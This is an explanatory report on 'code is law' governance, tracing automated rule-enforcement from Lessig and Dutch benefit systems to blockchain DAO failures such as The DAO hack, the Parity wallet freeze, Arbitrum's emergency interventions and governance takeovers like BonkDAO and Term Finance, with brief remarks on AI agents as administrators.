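# Failures of code-is-law governance and lessons for AI agents running institutions

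## What does "code is law" mean?

"Code is law" describes institutions in which software applies the rules without an official in between. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous in 1999 to observe that software regulates behaviour online much as statutes regulate it elsewhere. People in blockchain circles later turned it into the principle that whatever the code permits is legitimate, which Lessig's own writing does not support.

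### From observation to principle

Lessig thought that people who feared government control of the internet were overlooking the control its engineers already had. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) gave the example of the protocols that carry internet traffic, which pass data between networks without identifying what the data contain or who really sent them. That design makes censorship hard, but it also makes a German ban on Nazi propaganda hard to enforce. Software design also affects privacy. A website that must keep children out could ask for a digital certificate confirming only that the visitor is an adult, or for one that also gives the visitor's name and address, as a driving licence does. Whoever writes the software decides how much privacy visitors keep. Lessig wanted the public to have a part in such decisions and to examine software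 as critically as they examine acts of Congress. In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) had already asked how software would regulate and whether it would do so in the open. His argument does not imply that a program's results are fair, or that anyone ought to accept them.

The principle came with blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies, so that no single operator can alter it. Some blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and move them automatically when certain conditions are met. *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024) describes these systems as a move from the rule of law toward a "rule of code", because nobody can stop a program by putting pressure on one operator. Regulators could contact the software companies Lessig wrote about, but a smart contract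 need not have a company behind it.

The fullest statement of the principle comes from Ethereum Classic, a blockchain that split from Ethereum in 2016. Ethereum had just carried out a hard fork (a change to a blockchain's rules that older software rejects) to undo the draining of an investment fund called The DAO, and those who objected kept the old chain running. Ethereum Classic's community page *Code is Law* calls a contract's code the "ultimate arbiter" of what happens on the chain. Under this principle, people who use a contract accept whatever its code does, including mistakes, and are owed a refund only if the code provides for one.

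Arvicco (2016), another of the dissenters, took a weaker position in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, comparing the principle to the law of gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but the person who pushed it can still go to prison if it kills a passer-by. On this reading, transactions on the blockchain are final, but courts can still deal with theft, so a victim can sue the thief. On the stronger reading there was no theft, because the code allowed the transfer. The Ethereum Classic page is inconsistent about which reading it supports, since it also says that supporters may favour the return of stolen funds by legal means outside the chain. Zou argues in *Code* that blockchains are not outside the legal system at all.

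### How a coded rule differs from a written one

Lessig treated software as a kind of architecture, like a locked door or a speed bump. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, thought the comparison half right. Like a lock, software works without a guard and prevents the forbidden act instead of punishing it afterwards. A trespasser can enter a neighbour's house and face court later, but a visitor without the password never gets into the website. Unlike a lock, which can apply only a very crude rule, a program can apply one of almost any complexity. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual drinks machine that refuses to serve anyone who has ever hit or shaken another machine. Programmers can automate any rule they can state precisely in the form "if X happens, then Y", and the program can apply it millions of times at almost no cost.

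Somebody has to interpret a written rule to decide what it requires in a particular case, but a coded rule is applied exactly as programmed, including any errors, regardless of what its author meant. Grimmelmann observes that a programmer who later sees that the outcome was wrong can only change the rule for future cases. The person affected can't plead special circumstances either, because the only facts that count are those the programmer thought relevant when writing the program.

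Legal theorists describe this loss by distinguishing rules from standards. A rule such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" settles cases in advance, while a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves someone to weigh the weather, the traffic and the reason for the hurry. Rules are predictable and treat like cases alike, but they give bad results in cases their makers did not foresee. Grimmelmann places software at the extreme rule-bound end. Human officials can soften even a precise rule by how they describe the facts, but a program leaves no room for that. Grimmelmann still thought software well suited to running auction sites and stock exchanges, where the rules are simple and everyone knows them.

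Nobody can foresee every case a rule will have to cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words their "open texture", and thought no drafting could remove it. Economists similarly call contracts incomplete because the parties cannot list, or cannot afford to list, everything that might happen. Courts and contracting parties fill such gaps when a case arises, but a program has to produce some result at once, even for a case its author never thought of.

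### How a DAO turns a vote into a payment

The purest institutions of this kind are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which smart contracts and members' votes control the funds and rules. Votes usually come with governance tokens, which people can buy and sell like shares. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the contracts and documentation of 48 DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for the size of their treasuries in May 2024.

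Suppose a member of one of these DAOs wants it to spend treasury funds on a security audit. The member submits a proposal containing the payment instruction. In 19 of the 48 DAOs, only members with a minimum number of votes can submit proposals, and in 13 only certain trusted members can. Many DAOs then delay voting so that others can read the proposal. The delay is one to seven days in 11 DAOs, and eight have no delay. Each member's voting weight depends on their tokens. To pass, the proposal normally needs a majority and a quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes the result valid. Some DAOs have further requirements, such as the 80,000-vote lead required by Aave, a lending service.

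In half of the sample, members vote on the blockchain itself. Anyone may then call the function that checks the tally, and an approved proposal typically enters a timelock, a compulsory delay that gives members who dislike the decision time to withdraw their money before it executes. The timelock lasts one to three days in the DAOs that have one, but nine of the 24 do not. Eleven of the 24 also have a veto authority, usually a group of people who share control of a digital wallet and can cancel the proposal before it executes. If nobody cancels it, anyone can trigger execution, and the contract pays the auditor.

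The contract never checks whether the audit is worth the money or whether the auditor exists. A proposal to send the whole treasury to the proposer could pass through the same process. Taking control of a DAO or its money through its own voting procedure is called a governance attack.

The other 24 DAOs vote on an outside website, and a trusted group then carries out the result. That group can block a decision by doing nothing. "Code is law" is therefore still an aspiration for half of these organisations, because they rely on people to carry out their votes.

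The people who run DAOs disagree about how much of the code should be open to change. In a podcast discussion summarised in Curve's *DAO on Trial*, Michael Egorov of the exchange Curve preferred fixed rules, especially for the token supply, so that voters cannot create new tokens to cover up their problems. Marc Zeller of Aave replied that no team can foresee all future conditions and that rigid systems can fail when someone has made a mistake. However, voters who can change a rule to fix a mistake can also abuse that power. LexDAO (2022), a group of lawyers and programmers, proposed that Wyoming let each DAO state its position on this when it registers. The options ran from "presumptive code deference", with human intervention only in emergencies, to an ordinary written agreement that overrides the software.

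### How public agencies and platforms arrived at the same place

Government offices came to depend on software more gradually. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch student grant system. At first, officials knew most of their applicants and judged each one individually, an approach known as street-level bureaucracy. Their discretion also led to unfair decisions. They gave women less than men on the ground that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university too.

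Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided, and a person reviewed a case only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, applicants and other agencies' databases supply the information, and most of the remaining staff build and maintain the system. Discretion has moved to the designers, who must decide what a vague statutory term means before they can program it. They can get the law wrong. For example, a Dutch court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules built into the student-grant software.

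An automated decision system is software that decides, or in practice settles, an individual's entitlement, debt or penalty. Such systems now handle most of the routine work in some agencies. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide some 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. One benefit is that software isn't influenced by seeing an applicant arrive by car. Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, whose research Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the entire process. Most errors came where it supported only part of the process, because officials trusted it too much. This suggests that having a human in the process doesn't ensure that mistakes will be caught.

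Benefits agencies have in practice given software much the finality that "code is law" implies, though none ever professed the idea. Their programs were supposed to carry out statutes, and a court could overrule them, but a program's result stood unless a citizen noticed the error, objected and found someone able to correct it. In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Staff could not always delete a mistaken entry, and had to attach a note saying that it was wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by computer, also relied on results standing unless someone challenged them and got them corrected.

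Social media companies also use software to enforce their rules. Hassan and De Filippi note in *The Expansion of Algorithmic Governance* that these companies' user bases dwarf the populations of nation states. Automated moderation compares new posts with material the company has already banned, or uses a statistical model to estimate whether a post breaks a rule. It then removes the post, hides it or suspends the account. The model learns its rule from examples, so nobody writes it out line by line. Hassan and De Filippi think that machine learning can give coded rules some of the flexibility of ordinary legal language, at the risk of bias against minorities. But the final decision often still depends on a strict cutoff, so a small difference in the model's score can determine whether a post stays up.

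### Three ways to fail, and a new kind of administrator

The failures of these institutions fall under three headings. One is rigidity, which means applying a rule as encoded when its purpose calls for something else, with no quick way to correct the mistake. For example, Dutch drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing could once get a speeding fine reduced, but Bovens and Zouridis found that neither the law nor the organisation allowed this under the automated system introduced in 1990.

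A system's exploitability is how easily someone can gain by meeting its formal conditions in a way that defeats the purpose of those conditions. For example, a shopper who adds a coat to an order to qualify for free delivery, then returns the coat the next day, has exploited the shop's software without breaking into it.

Recourse is a usable way to learn of a decision, contest it and have it reversed by someone with the power to do so. A person has no recourse if their email provider locks their account after a false fraud alert and answers every complaint with an automatic reply. A formal right to appeal may not be enough. Drivers could appeal Dutch traffic fines to a prosecutor, but the agency that collects the fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

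Grimmelmann noted that the computers of 2005 could not hold a conversation with their users and could give only the reasons for a decision that a programmer had written in advance. Language models can converse and can follow a person's explanation of an unusual situation. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as payments, databases or votes. Institutions can give it work that once needed either an official or a fixed program. An agent told about the missing traffic sign could recognise why it matters. It could cancel the fine only if its mandate allowed it to, the mandate being the task and limits that the people it represents have approved. People could also deceive the agent with false explanations.

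## What happens when the code is wrong?

Blockchain designers set out to make programs hard to change, which also makes mistakes hard to correct. The first large DAO ran into this problem within weeks of opening.

### The DAO and the fork

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers, whose members were to vote on which ventures to back. DuPont, in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, reconstructed its short history from online discussions and conversations with its developers. A small company called Slock.it designed the software, which was only about 900 lines long. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016, an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people paid in almost 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), about 14% of all the ether in existence.

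Members who wanted to leave could use a "split" function, which moved their share into a new "child" fund. The flaw was that the contract paid out before it lowered the member's balance. Suppose the fund holds 100 ether, of which the attacker paid in 10:

1. The attacker asks to withdraw. The contract looks up the attacker's balance, which is 10, and sends 10 ether.
2. The receiving address is itself a program, which runs whenever money arrives. The attacker has written it to ask for another withdrawal at once.
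3. The contract has not yet reached the line that lowers the balance, so the balance is still 10 and the contract sends 10 more.
4. After five rounds the attacker's program stops asking. The contract finally sets the balance to zero, but the attacker now has 50 ether, 40 of which belonged to other members.

Programmers call this a reentrancy attack, because the attacker enters the function again before it has finished. Lowering the balance before sending the money would have prevented it, since the balance would have been zero by the second request. In the real attack, the money went into a child fund rather than straight to the attacker.

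The developers already knew about this kind of attack. Programmers had described it publicly by 9 June, and another project, MakerDAO, had tried it on its own contract, confirmed that it worked and warned the developers. Slock.it prepared a corrected version, but the members had to vote for it after a proposed two-week review, and then Ethereum's miners, who ran the computers that processed transactions, had to adopt it. Slock.it and some members searched the existing code for the flaw and found nothing. On 12 June Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced that no funds were at risk. Five days later an attacker began to drain the fund, and eventually took about 3.69 million ether, worth roughly $50 million at the time.

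The waiting periods that had delayed the repair also delayed the attacker, who could not take the ether out of the child fund for at least four weeks. Ethereum's developers gathered in a private chat channel and pressed the main exchanges to stop trading ether, so the attacker would have nowhere to sell it. Some exchanges resisted for fear of causing a panic, then gave in. Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organised volunteers who used the same flaw to move the remaining money before anyone else could steal it.

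The developers first planned a soft fork, which tightens the rules in a way that older software still accepts. Miners would have refused any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its child funds. The developers dropped the plan after researchers noticed, shortly before it was due to start, that it would let anyone jam the network cheaply. An attacker could send transactions that required a long computation and touched The DAO only at the very end. Miners would have to run the whole computation before discovering that they had to reject the transaction, and they could not charge a fee for it.

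The remaining option was a hard fork. On 20 July 2016, new Ethereum software moved The DAO's ether into a contract that could only pay the members back, without reversing any other transactions. Most miners installed the software, but the attacker kept the ether on Ethereum Classic, the chain that continued without the change.

Supporters of the fork argued that everybody knew what the contract was supposed to do, the money was still within reach, and thousands of people would get it back while only the attacker would lose out. DuPont found that moderates took the fork as a sign that Ethereum and its leaders were flexible and practical. Opponents replied that people use a blockchain because no group can change the balances. They argued that if the developers could do it for a good reason, they could do it again for a worse one, or because a government told them to. In a letter, someone claiming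 to be the attacker invoked "code is law" in its stronger sense, describing the withdrawals as the use of a feature. Some members agreed even though they stood to lose money.

The opponents had a good point about who made the decision. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, backed the fork and was also one of The DAO's 12 "curators", prominent people who had lent the project their names. Owners of only 5.5% of all ether took part in a hurried poll just before the fork. The result was 87% in favour, but a quarter of the yes votes came from a single address. The better evidence of consent is that most people moved to the new chain when they could have stayed on the old one, although they may just have followed the developers and the Ethereum name.

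### The Parity wallets

Sixteen months later, a mistake locked up money on Ethereum without anyone stealing it. Parity Technologies, co-founded by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, offered a wallet that could require several people to approve a payment. To keep fees down, each wallet held very little code and relied on a shared library, a separate contract with the instructions for sending money. Parity had neglected to give the library an owner. On 6 November 2017, a user claimed ownership of it and then triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident.

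When the library disappeared, 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether could no longer send anything. The owners still had their passwords and could see their balances on the blockchain, but the instructions for spending the money were gone.

In some ways this was an easier case than The DAO. No thief was trying to take the money, nobody else had a claim to it, and a repair would have given each owner back exactly what they had. In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed restoring a corrected copy of the library at its old address, which would have required another hard fork. In a poll weighted by ether, about 55% of the vote was against the proposal and 39% was for it. Ethereum never adopted the proposal, and the money stayed locked.

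Many opponents had accepted The DAO's rescue as a one-off and did not want rescues to become routine. They also blamed Parity. An outside contributor had suggested months earlier that the company set an owner for the library, and it had put the change off as a mere convenience. Another split would have done more damage than the one in 2016, because many more businesses now relied on there being a single Ethereum.

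### Compound's seven-day wait

A DAO can avoid a fork by letting its members vote to replace faulty contracts. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, works this way. It rewards users with its governance token, COMP. In September 2021, its members approved Proposal 62, which changed how the contract calculated those rewards. The new code used "greater than" in a comparison that needed "greater than or equal to", so the contract credited some users with far more COMP than they had earned. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Plöschberger, Buller and Ballandies, 2026) puts the potential impact at $80–90 million.

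People noticed the error within hours, but nobody could stop the payments. A repair had to go through the same procedure as any other proposal, with two days of review, three of voting and two in a timelock. During those seven days anyone with a mistaken credit could collect it. On 3 October somebody called a public function that topped up the contract from a reserve, which made about 200,000 more tokens available to collect.

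Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, had to ask recipients to return the tokens. He offered a 10% reward to those who did and threatened to report the others' gains to the US tax authority, a threat he soon publicly regretted. Some people returned their tokens, and the members eventually approved a repair by vote.

The DAO's delays gave people time to respond because they applied to withdrawals as well as repairs, whereas Compound's delay applied only to the repair, so the protocol lost money while the fix waited. Nobody had spotted the mistake in Proposal 62 during its own timelock. Plöschberger and colleagues see this as a general problem, because a DAO that removes its administrators to prevent abuse also removes the people who could act quickly in an emergency.

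### KelpDAO and the Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records them there, lets a small group of people override its code. Any nine of the 12 members of its DAO's Security Council can replace the network's core contracts immediately. The council used this power to take back stolen money after an attack on KelpDAO in April 2026.

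KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents deposited ether, and lets people move it between blockchains over a "bridge". The bridge releases tokens on one chain when it receives a message that matching assets exist on another. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that KelpDAO's bridge needed only one verifier to confirm each message. On 18 April attackers got a false message confirmed, and the bridge released 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attackers then used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from Aave and other lending services. Travers Smith does not count this as an ordinary programming bug, because the contracts worked as written but the arrangements around them let a false message through.

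About 30,766 of the borrowed ether, worth $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum. Normally, only the holder of an address's private key, a secret number that works like a signature, can move money out of it. On the night of 20–21 April, the council moved the ether without the key. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that receives messages from Ethereum with a version that could impersonate any sender. It then sent a transfer in the attackers' name to an address that only a vote of the DAO can unlock, and restored the original contract. This all happened in a single Ethereum transaction. Nobody had to install new software, and the chain did not split.

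The DAO's own rules let the council upgrade contracts in an emergency. Travers Smith notes that this power was part of the design, but that many users may not have known about it. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, the council also had information from law enforcement about who the attackers were. Council member Griff Green, who had organised the volunteers at The DAO ten years earlier, said the council had acted after "countless hours of debates".

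Most people who replied to the council's announcement were grateful, but several were uneasy about the power it had revealed. Robby Greenfield approved of the rescue but pointed out that nine people could also use the power to impersonate any address for other purposes. Greenfield also acknowledged that not having a council has a drawback, since Aave's voting procedure had been too slow to adjust its lending settings during the same crisis. Another commenter asked what would stop the council from acting in a less clear case, since it had published no criteria. Travers Smith raises the possibility that investigators might trace stolen money to the wrong address, leading a council to take money from an innocent person.

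The objection that delayed the money most came from outside Arbitrum. On 1 May lawyers served the DAO with a notice forbidding it to move the ether. Their clients had won judgments against North Korea in American courts, totalling about $877 million before interest. Investigators had publicly attributed the KelpDAO attack to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, so these creditors argued that the ether was North Korean property and should go towards their judgments. A participant in the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues, 2026), the proposal to release the money, answered that a thief does not come to own what he steals. On that view, the ether still belonged to the people who had lost it, and giving it to the creditors would compensate one group of victims at the expense of another.

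Aave's American company asked the court to lift the notice. On 8 May the judge allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to a wallet the company controlled, on condition that the restriction still applied to the ether there. The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move USD71m in recovered Kelp ETH* calls the ruling procedural, because it left open whether the creditors could claim the money. L2BEAT, a group that voted for the transfer, said in the same discussion that the DAO had chosen this freely, not under outside legal pressure. That is hard to accept in full, because although the court had not ordered the DAO to vote for the transfer, the notice had blocked the original plan, and the new plan sent the money only where the judge had said it could go.

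The council can act far faster than the members who are supposed to oversee it. It froze the ether within three days of the theft, whereas releasing it by the normal procedure takes about 49 days, according to the timetable published on the voting site Goverland. The timetable allows two weeks for discussion and a preliminary poll, 17 days for the formal vote and the delay before it, and 18 days before the decision takes effect. In May the council also made an ordinary repair, fixing a flaw in the network's own timelock contract less than three days after hearing of it, according to a second notice from Arbitrum. At Compound the same kind of repair would have had to wait for a vote.

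The council took money from an attacker again on 30 October 2026, after thieves had robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It used the same method to move 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens out of an attacker's address, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Binance asked the DAO for the money a week later. It offered unlimited cover for any legal losses of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the network's developers, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). By early December the vote had reached its quorum of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

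### Who gets a correction?

People outside the code had to make every one of these corrections, and they could usually do so only while the money was still within reach. The DAO's members were lucky that the attacker had to wait to withdraw the money. The ether frozen on Arbitrum was worth only about a quarter of what the attackers had taken from KelpDAO. But time alone doesn't explain who got their money back, because Parity's customers had no deadline and still didn't recover theirs.

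The size of the loss seems to matter too. The DAO held 14% of all ether, so a large part of the community had a direct interest in its rescue. The Parity wallets held about 0.5%, and Parity's influence wasn't enough to secure a rescue, even though few companies were more central to Ethereum. But size is hard to separate from the other differences between the two cases. Ethereum was barely a year old when The DAO was hacked, and by 2018 people had seen a fork split the network.

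The people who make a correction also need others to accept their right to make it. A hard fork needs the agreement of operators across a whole network, which is easier to get when the network is small. In November 2025 attackers used a rounding error to steal more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange that runs on several blockchains. One was Gnosis Chain, a much smaller network than Ethereum. Its operators first agreed on a soft fork that stopped the attacker from moving the money, then carried out a hard fork in December to recover about $9 million. Ethereum did not fork, although far more of the stolen money was there. Arbitrum's council did not need to persuade the network's operators, because the DAO had already given it the power to act. But it still had to answer to people who wanted to know the limits of that power, and a court had to decide what could happen to the money.

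Most people who lose money on a blockchain never get anyone to intervene. Somebody who sends one ether to a mistyped address has normally lost it for good, even if everyone agrees it was a mistake. Organising a fork or convening nine council members takes the same effort whether the loss is one ether or a million, and people have so far done so only for large sums.

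## How can a DAO be taken over by following its own rules?

In a governance attack, the code works exactly as written, and the attacker only has to win a vote. By contrast, Compound lost reward tokens in 2021 because of a programming mistake.

### The price of a vote

An attack pays when the assets a vote controls are worth more than it costs to win the vote. *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, an analysis by the investment firm a16z crypto, therefore considers a DAO secure only if an attacker would lose money after paying for the votes and for the effort of using them. The attacker's votes must reach the quorum and outnumber the votes against. If hardly anyone else takes part, the attacker only needs to buy enough votes to reach the quorum. The token market can't keep attackers out because they behave like keen supporters, buying large amounts even as the price rises.

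An attacker stood to make a large profit by taking over BonkDAO, which held a treasury of BONK, a joke currency on the Solana blockchain. On 30 June 2026, someone using an anonymous wallet submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO", promising reform and rewards for people who voted yes. Members had six days to notice that it also contained an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $19.3 million, to a wallet the proposer controlled.

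The quorum was about 880 billion BONK, or 1% of the total supply. On 4 and 5 July another wallet gathered just over that amount, mostly on the exchanges Binance and Bybit, and on 6 July it voted yes. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports 882.4 billion BONK in favour and 0.7 billion against. The DAO had about 18,000 members, but only six wallets voted besides the attacker's, according to the security firm Halborn. BonkDAO had no timelock to delay execution, so the treasury was emptied as soon as the vote closed.

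Halborn and Rekt say the attacker spent about $4.4 million on votes. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis traced $8 million of purchases plus some borrowing. The lower figure fits better, since 882 billion BONK was worth about $3.8 million at the price used to value the treasury. The attack would have been profitable on either estimate.

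BonkDAO's treasury held about 5% of all BONK, and 1% was enough to control it as long as other members didn't vote. The attacker could therefore gain control of about five tokens for each one bought, and a different token price would not have changed that ratio much.

The attacker also still owned the purchased tokens after the vote. About an hour later, the voting wallet began selling $5.3 million of the BONK it had bought and borrowed, so the votes may have cost very little. But the stolen tokens were hard to turn into cash, because selling 5% of all BONK would have pushed its price down and BonkDAO had already contacted the exchanges and the police. The attacker sent $188,000 worth to an exchange and moved the rest into a new shared wallet.

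### Cheaper ways to win

Attackers can borrow votes instead of buying them. Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to hold a steady value, lost its assets on 17 April 2022 to someone who had borrowed a majority of the votes for a few seconds. The attacker used a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. The loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the borrower fails to repay.

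An attacker borrowed about $1 billion to obtain two-thirds of Beanstalk's votes. An emergency function allowed a two-thirds majority to execute a proposal immediately. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who then repaid the loan. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

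With a flash loan, an attacker pays only fees, so almost any treasury is worth attacking. A DAO can block this method by counting only the tokens that people held before voting began, since a flash loan must be repaid within a single transaction. An attacker can still use an ordinary loan, but has to put up collateral. In early 2022 the entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed large amounts of voting tokens in two lending DAOs, MakerDAO and Compound, but neither attempt succeeded.

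The attacker at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, persuaded other members to supply votes. In May 2023 the attacker bought some of its TORN tokens and submitted a proposal that looked almost identical to one the members had already accepted. They approved it, but this version had a self-destruct function, like the one that disabled the Parity wallets. After the vote, the attacker destroyed the approved program and put a different one in its place. The DAO treated the replacement as approved, and the new program let the attacker withdraw TORN from the DAO. The attacker took about $1 million, according to Fortune (2023), and then offered to give back control of the voting system.

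Plöschberger and colleagues blame the DAO's failure to check that the code it executed was the code its members had reviewed. A member who read only the description could not have spotted the trick. Even a member who read the code would have spotted it only by asking why a routine proposal needed to be able to destroy itself.

Members can also vote for something by accident. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a popular voting website, recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug changed a result, but affected voters could not correct their votes, because the blockchain does not allow it.

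In 2024 a group of buyers attacked Compound by hiding how many votes they had. They wanted the DAO to move some of its treasury into a fund they ran. Pahari and colleagues traced their tokens to 29 wallets, which had collected more than 560,000 COMP from four exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. Members discussing the threat on Compound's forum thought the group had about 325,000, less than half the real total.

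The group's first two proposals failed, and votes against fell each time, probably because members expected the next one to fail too. Voting on the third ended in July. About 564,000 of its 682,000 yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the final one came eight minutes before the deadline. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. The buyers agreed to cancel it before it executed, and Compound's members then appointed someone with the power to veto future proposals.

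Insiders may be able to buy votes with the DAO's own money and use them to outvote other members. In September 2026 a Compound member accused the Compound Foundation, which works on the DAO's behalf, of spending 8.42 million DAI (a token worth about a dollar) from the DAO's reserves on 344,780 COMP. The member alleged that the purchase raised the foundation's voting power on two important proposals (Harrison, 2026, *Compound Foundation accused of 'misappropriating' DAO funds*).

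An attacker could also pay people for their votes without buying their tokens. Vitalik Buterin has pointed out that small holders have good reason to sell their votes cheaply, because one small vote hardly ever changes the result. Delegates, who vote on behalf of other holders, could be even cheaper to bribe, because they may control far more votes than they own tokens and so would lose little if an attack destroyed the token's value. However, most delegates use a known name or pseudonym and would risk their reputation and possibly prosecution. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin Lending, a service that rents out votes, had too few available for an attack.

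### DAOs that nobody was watching

A DAO's contracts keep running after its members lose interest. Its token may become almost worthless while the contracts still control valuable assets, so an attack becomes more profitable as the project declines. *Governance Takeovers*, a report by Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, counts at least seven between 9 June and 6 August 2026. The total loss was about $22 million, most of it from BonkDAO.

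BarnBridge, a savings and lending project, had been inactive for years. Its users had once given its contracts permission to move USDC, a digital dollar, out of their wallets, a normal step when depositing money. Many never withdrew that permission. An attacker acquired about $600 worth of BarnBridge's voting tokens and proposed what looked like a routine software upgrade. Revoke.cash, which helps people cancel old permissions, notes that nobody voted against it.

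The upgrade took effect on 15 July and gave the attacker control of the contracts. Within minutes, the attacker had taken about $777,000 from some 50 wallets. The wallets' owners lost money held outside the DAO's treasury because of a vote in a project they had stopped using. Blockaid had publicly warned about the proposals the day before, according to Sandmark's *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns* (2026), but many of the old permissions were still in place.

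Three years earlier, an attacker targeted Synthetify, a trading project whose DAO had been inactive for ten months. The attacker first submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to check whether anyone was paying attention, and nobody else voted on any of them. A proposal with hidden code to withdraw the DAO's funds then passed without opposition in October 2023.

Term Finance, a lending service, was still active in August 2026, but hardly any of its customers were using their votes. Depositors in its investment vaults had seven days to veto changes to how their money was managed, but they could vote only after converting their vault shares into voting tokens, and most had never done so. The attacker therefore faced little opposition, according to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*. In the vault that held ether, only one other account had any voting tokens,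 and it held 0.05 of one. The attacker got 91% of the votes there by converting shares bought for half an ether, then about $1,200. Five other vaults had no voters, so $5 in each was enough to control the vote.

The attacker's proposals were titled as vetoes and urged depositors to vote yes. Once approved, they cut the seven-day delay to zero and transferred the money. The loss was about $8.5 million, or 68% of everything in the vaults, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). More than an hour later, the largest depositor converted 2,837 shares, thousands of times as many as the attacker had used in that vault. Depositors saved two smaller funds by converting shares, but most of the money was already gone. The security firm BlockSec concluded in *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) that a delay only postpones a theft unless someone can act during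 it.

Members can sometimes defeat a takeover if they notice it in time. In March 2026, someone spent about $1,800 on tokens of the lending service Moonwell and proposed to take over contracts holding $1.08 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). The proposal reached quorum, but members rallied against it. While voting was still open, 68% of votes were against the proposal, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack*, though some members feared that the attacker was holding back more tokens to vote with at the last minute.

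Members of Indexed Finance, an investment project in decline, narrowly voted down an attack in November 2023. They then proposed permanently locking the remaining treasury so that nobody would have a reason to try again. A second attacker arrived with more tokens, but too late to vote on the members' proposal, which would execute first. Neither side wanted the money destroyed, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

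A higher quorum would make votes more expensive to buy, but it could also stop a DAO with few active members from deciding anything. Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, failed in its first vote to shut itself down. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the project then cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth only about $26,000, and passed the proposal in October 2026.

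### How exposed are DAOs?

Feichtinger and colleagues searched papers, audits, news reports, blogs and social media for past attacks, and asked experts about others. They found 28 incidents on four blockchains and sorted them by method, counting an incident more than once if it combined several. Fourteen involved someone who controlled a large number of tokens, nine exploited bugs in code, nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they used, and four involved paying for votes. But almost all the serious weaknesses that auditors had reported were in code.

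The sample is small and excludes unreported attacks, but it suggests that auditors have been missing much of the danger. An auditor who looked only for bugs would have found nothing wrong at BonkDAO, because its weaknesses were a 1% quorum and a missing timelock, both settings that anyone could look up.

The researchers also measured 26 DAOs on Ethereum and related networks as of 31 March 2024. On average, only about 5% of a DAO's tokens had been used in its last five votes. Curve, with a turnout of 47%, raised that average considerably, and the other 25 averaged less than 4%. Abstaining is often sensible, because voting on a blockchain costs a fee and someone with few tokens has little influence on the result. Some developers hope that AI agents will vote for absent members.

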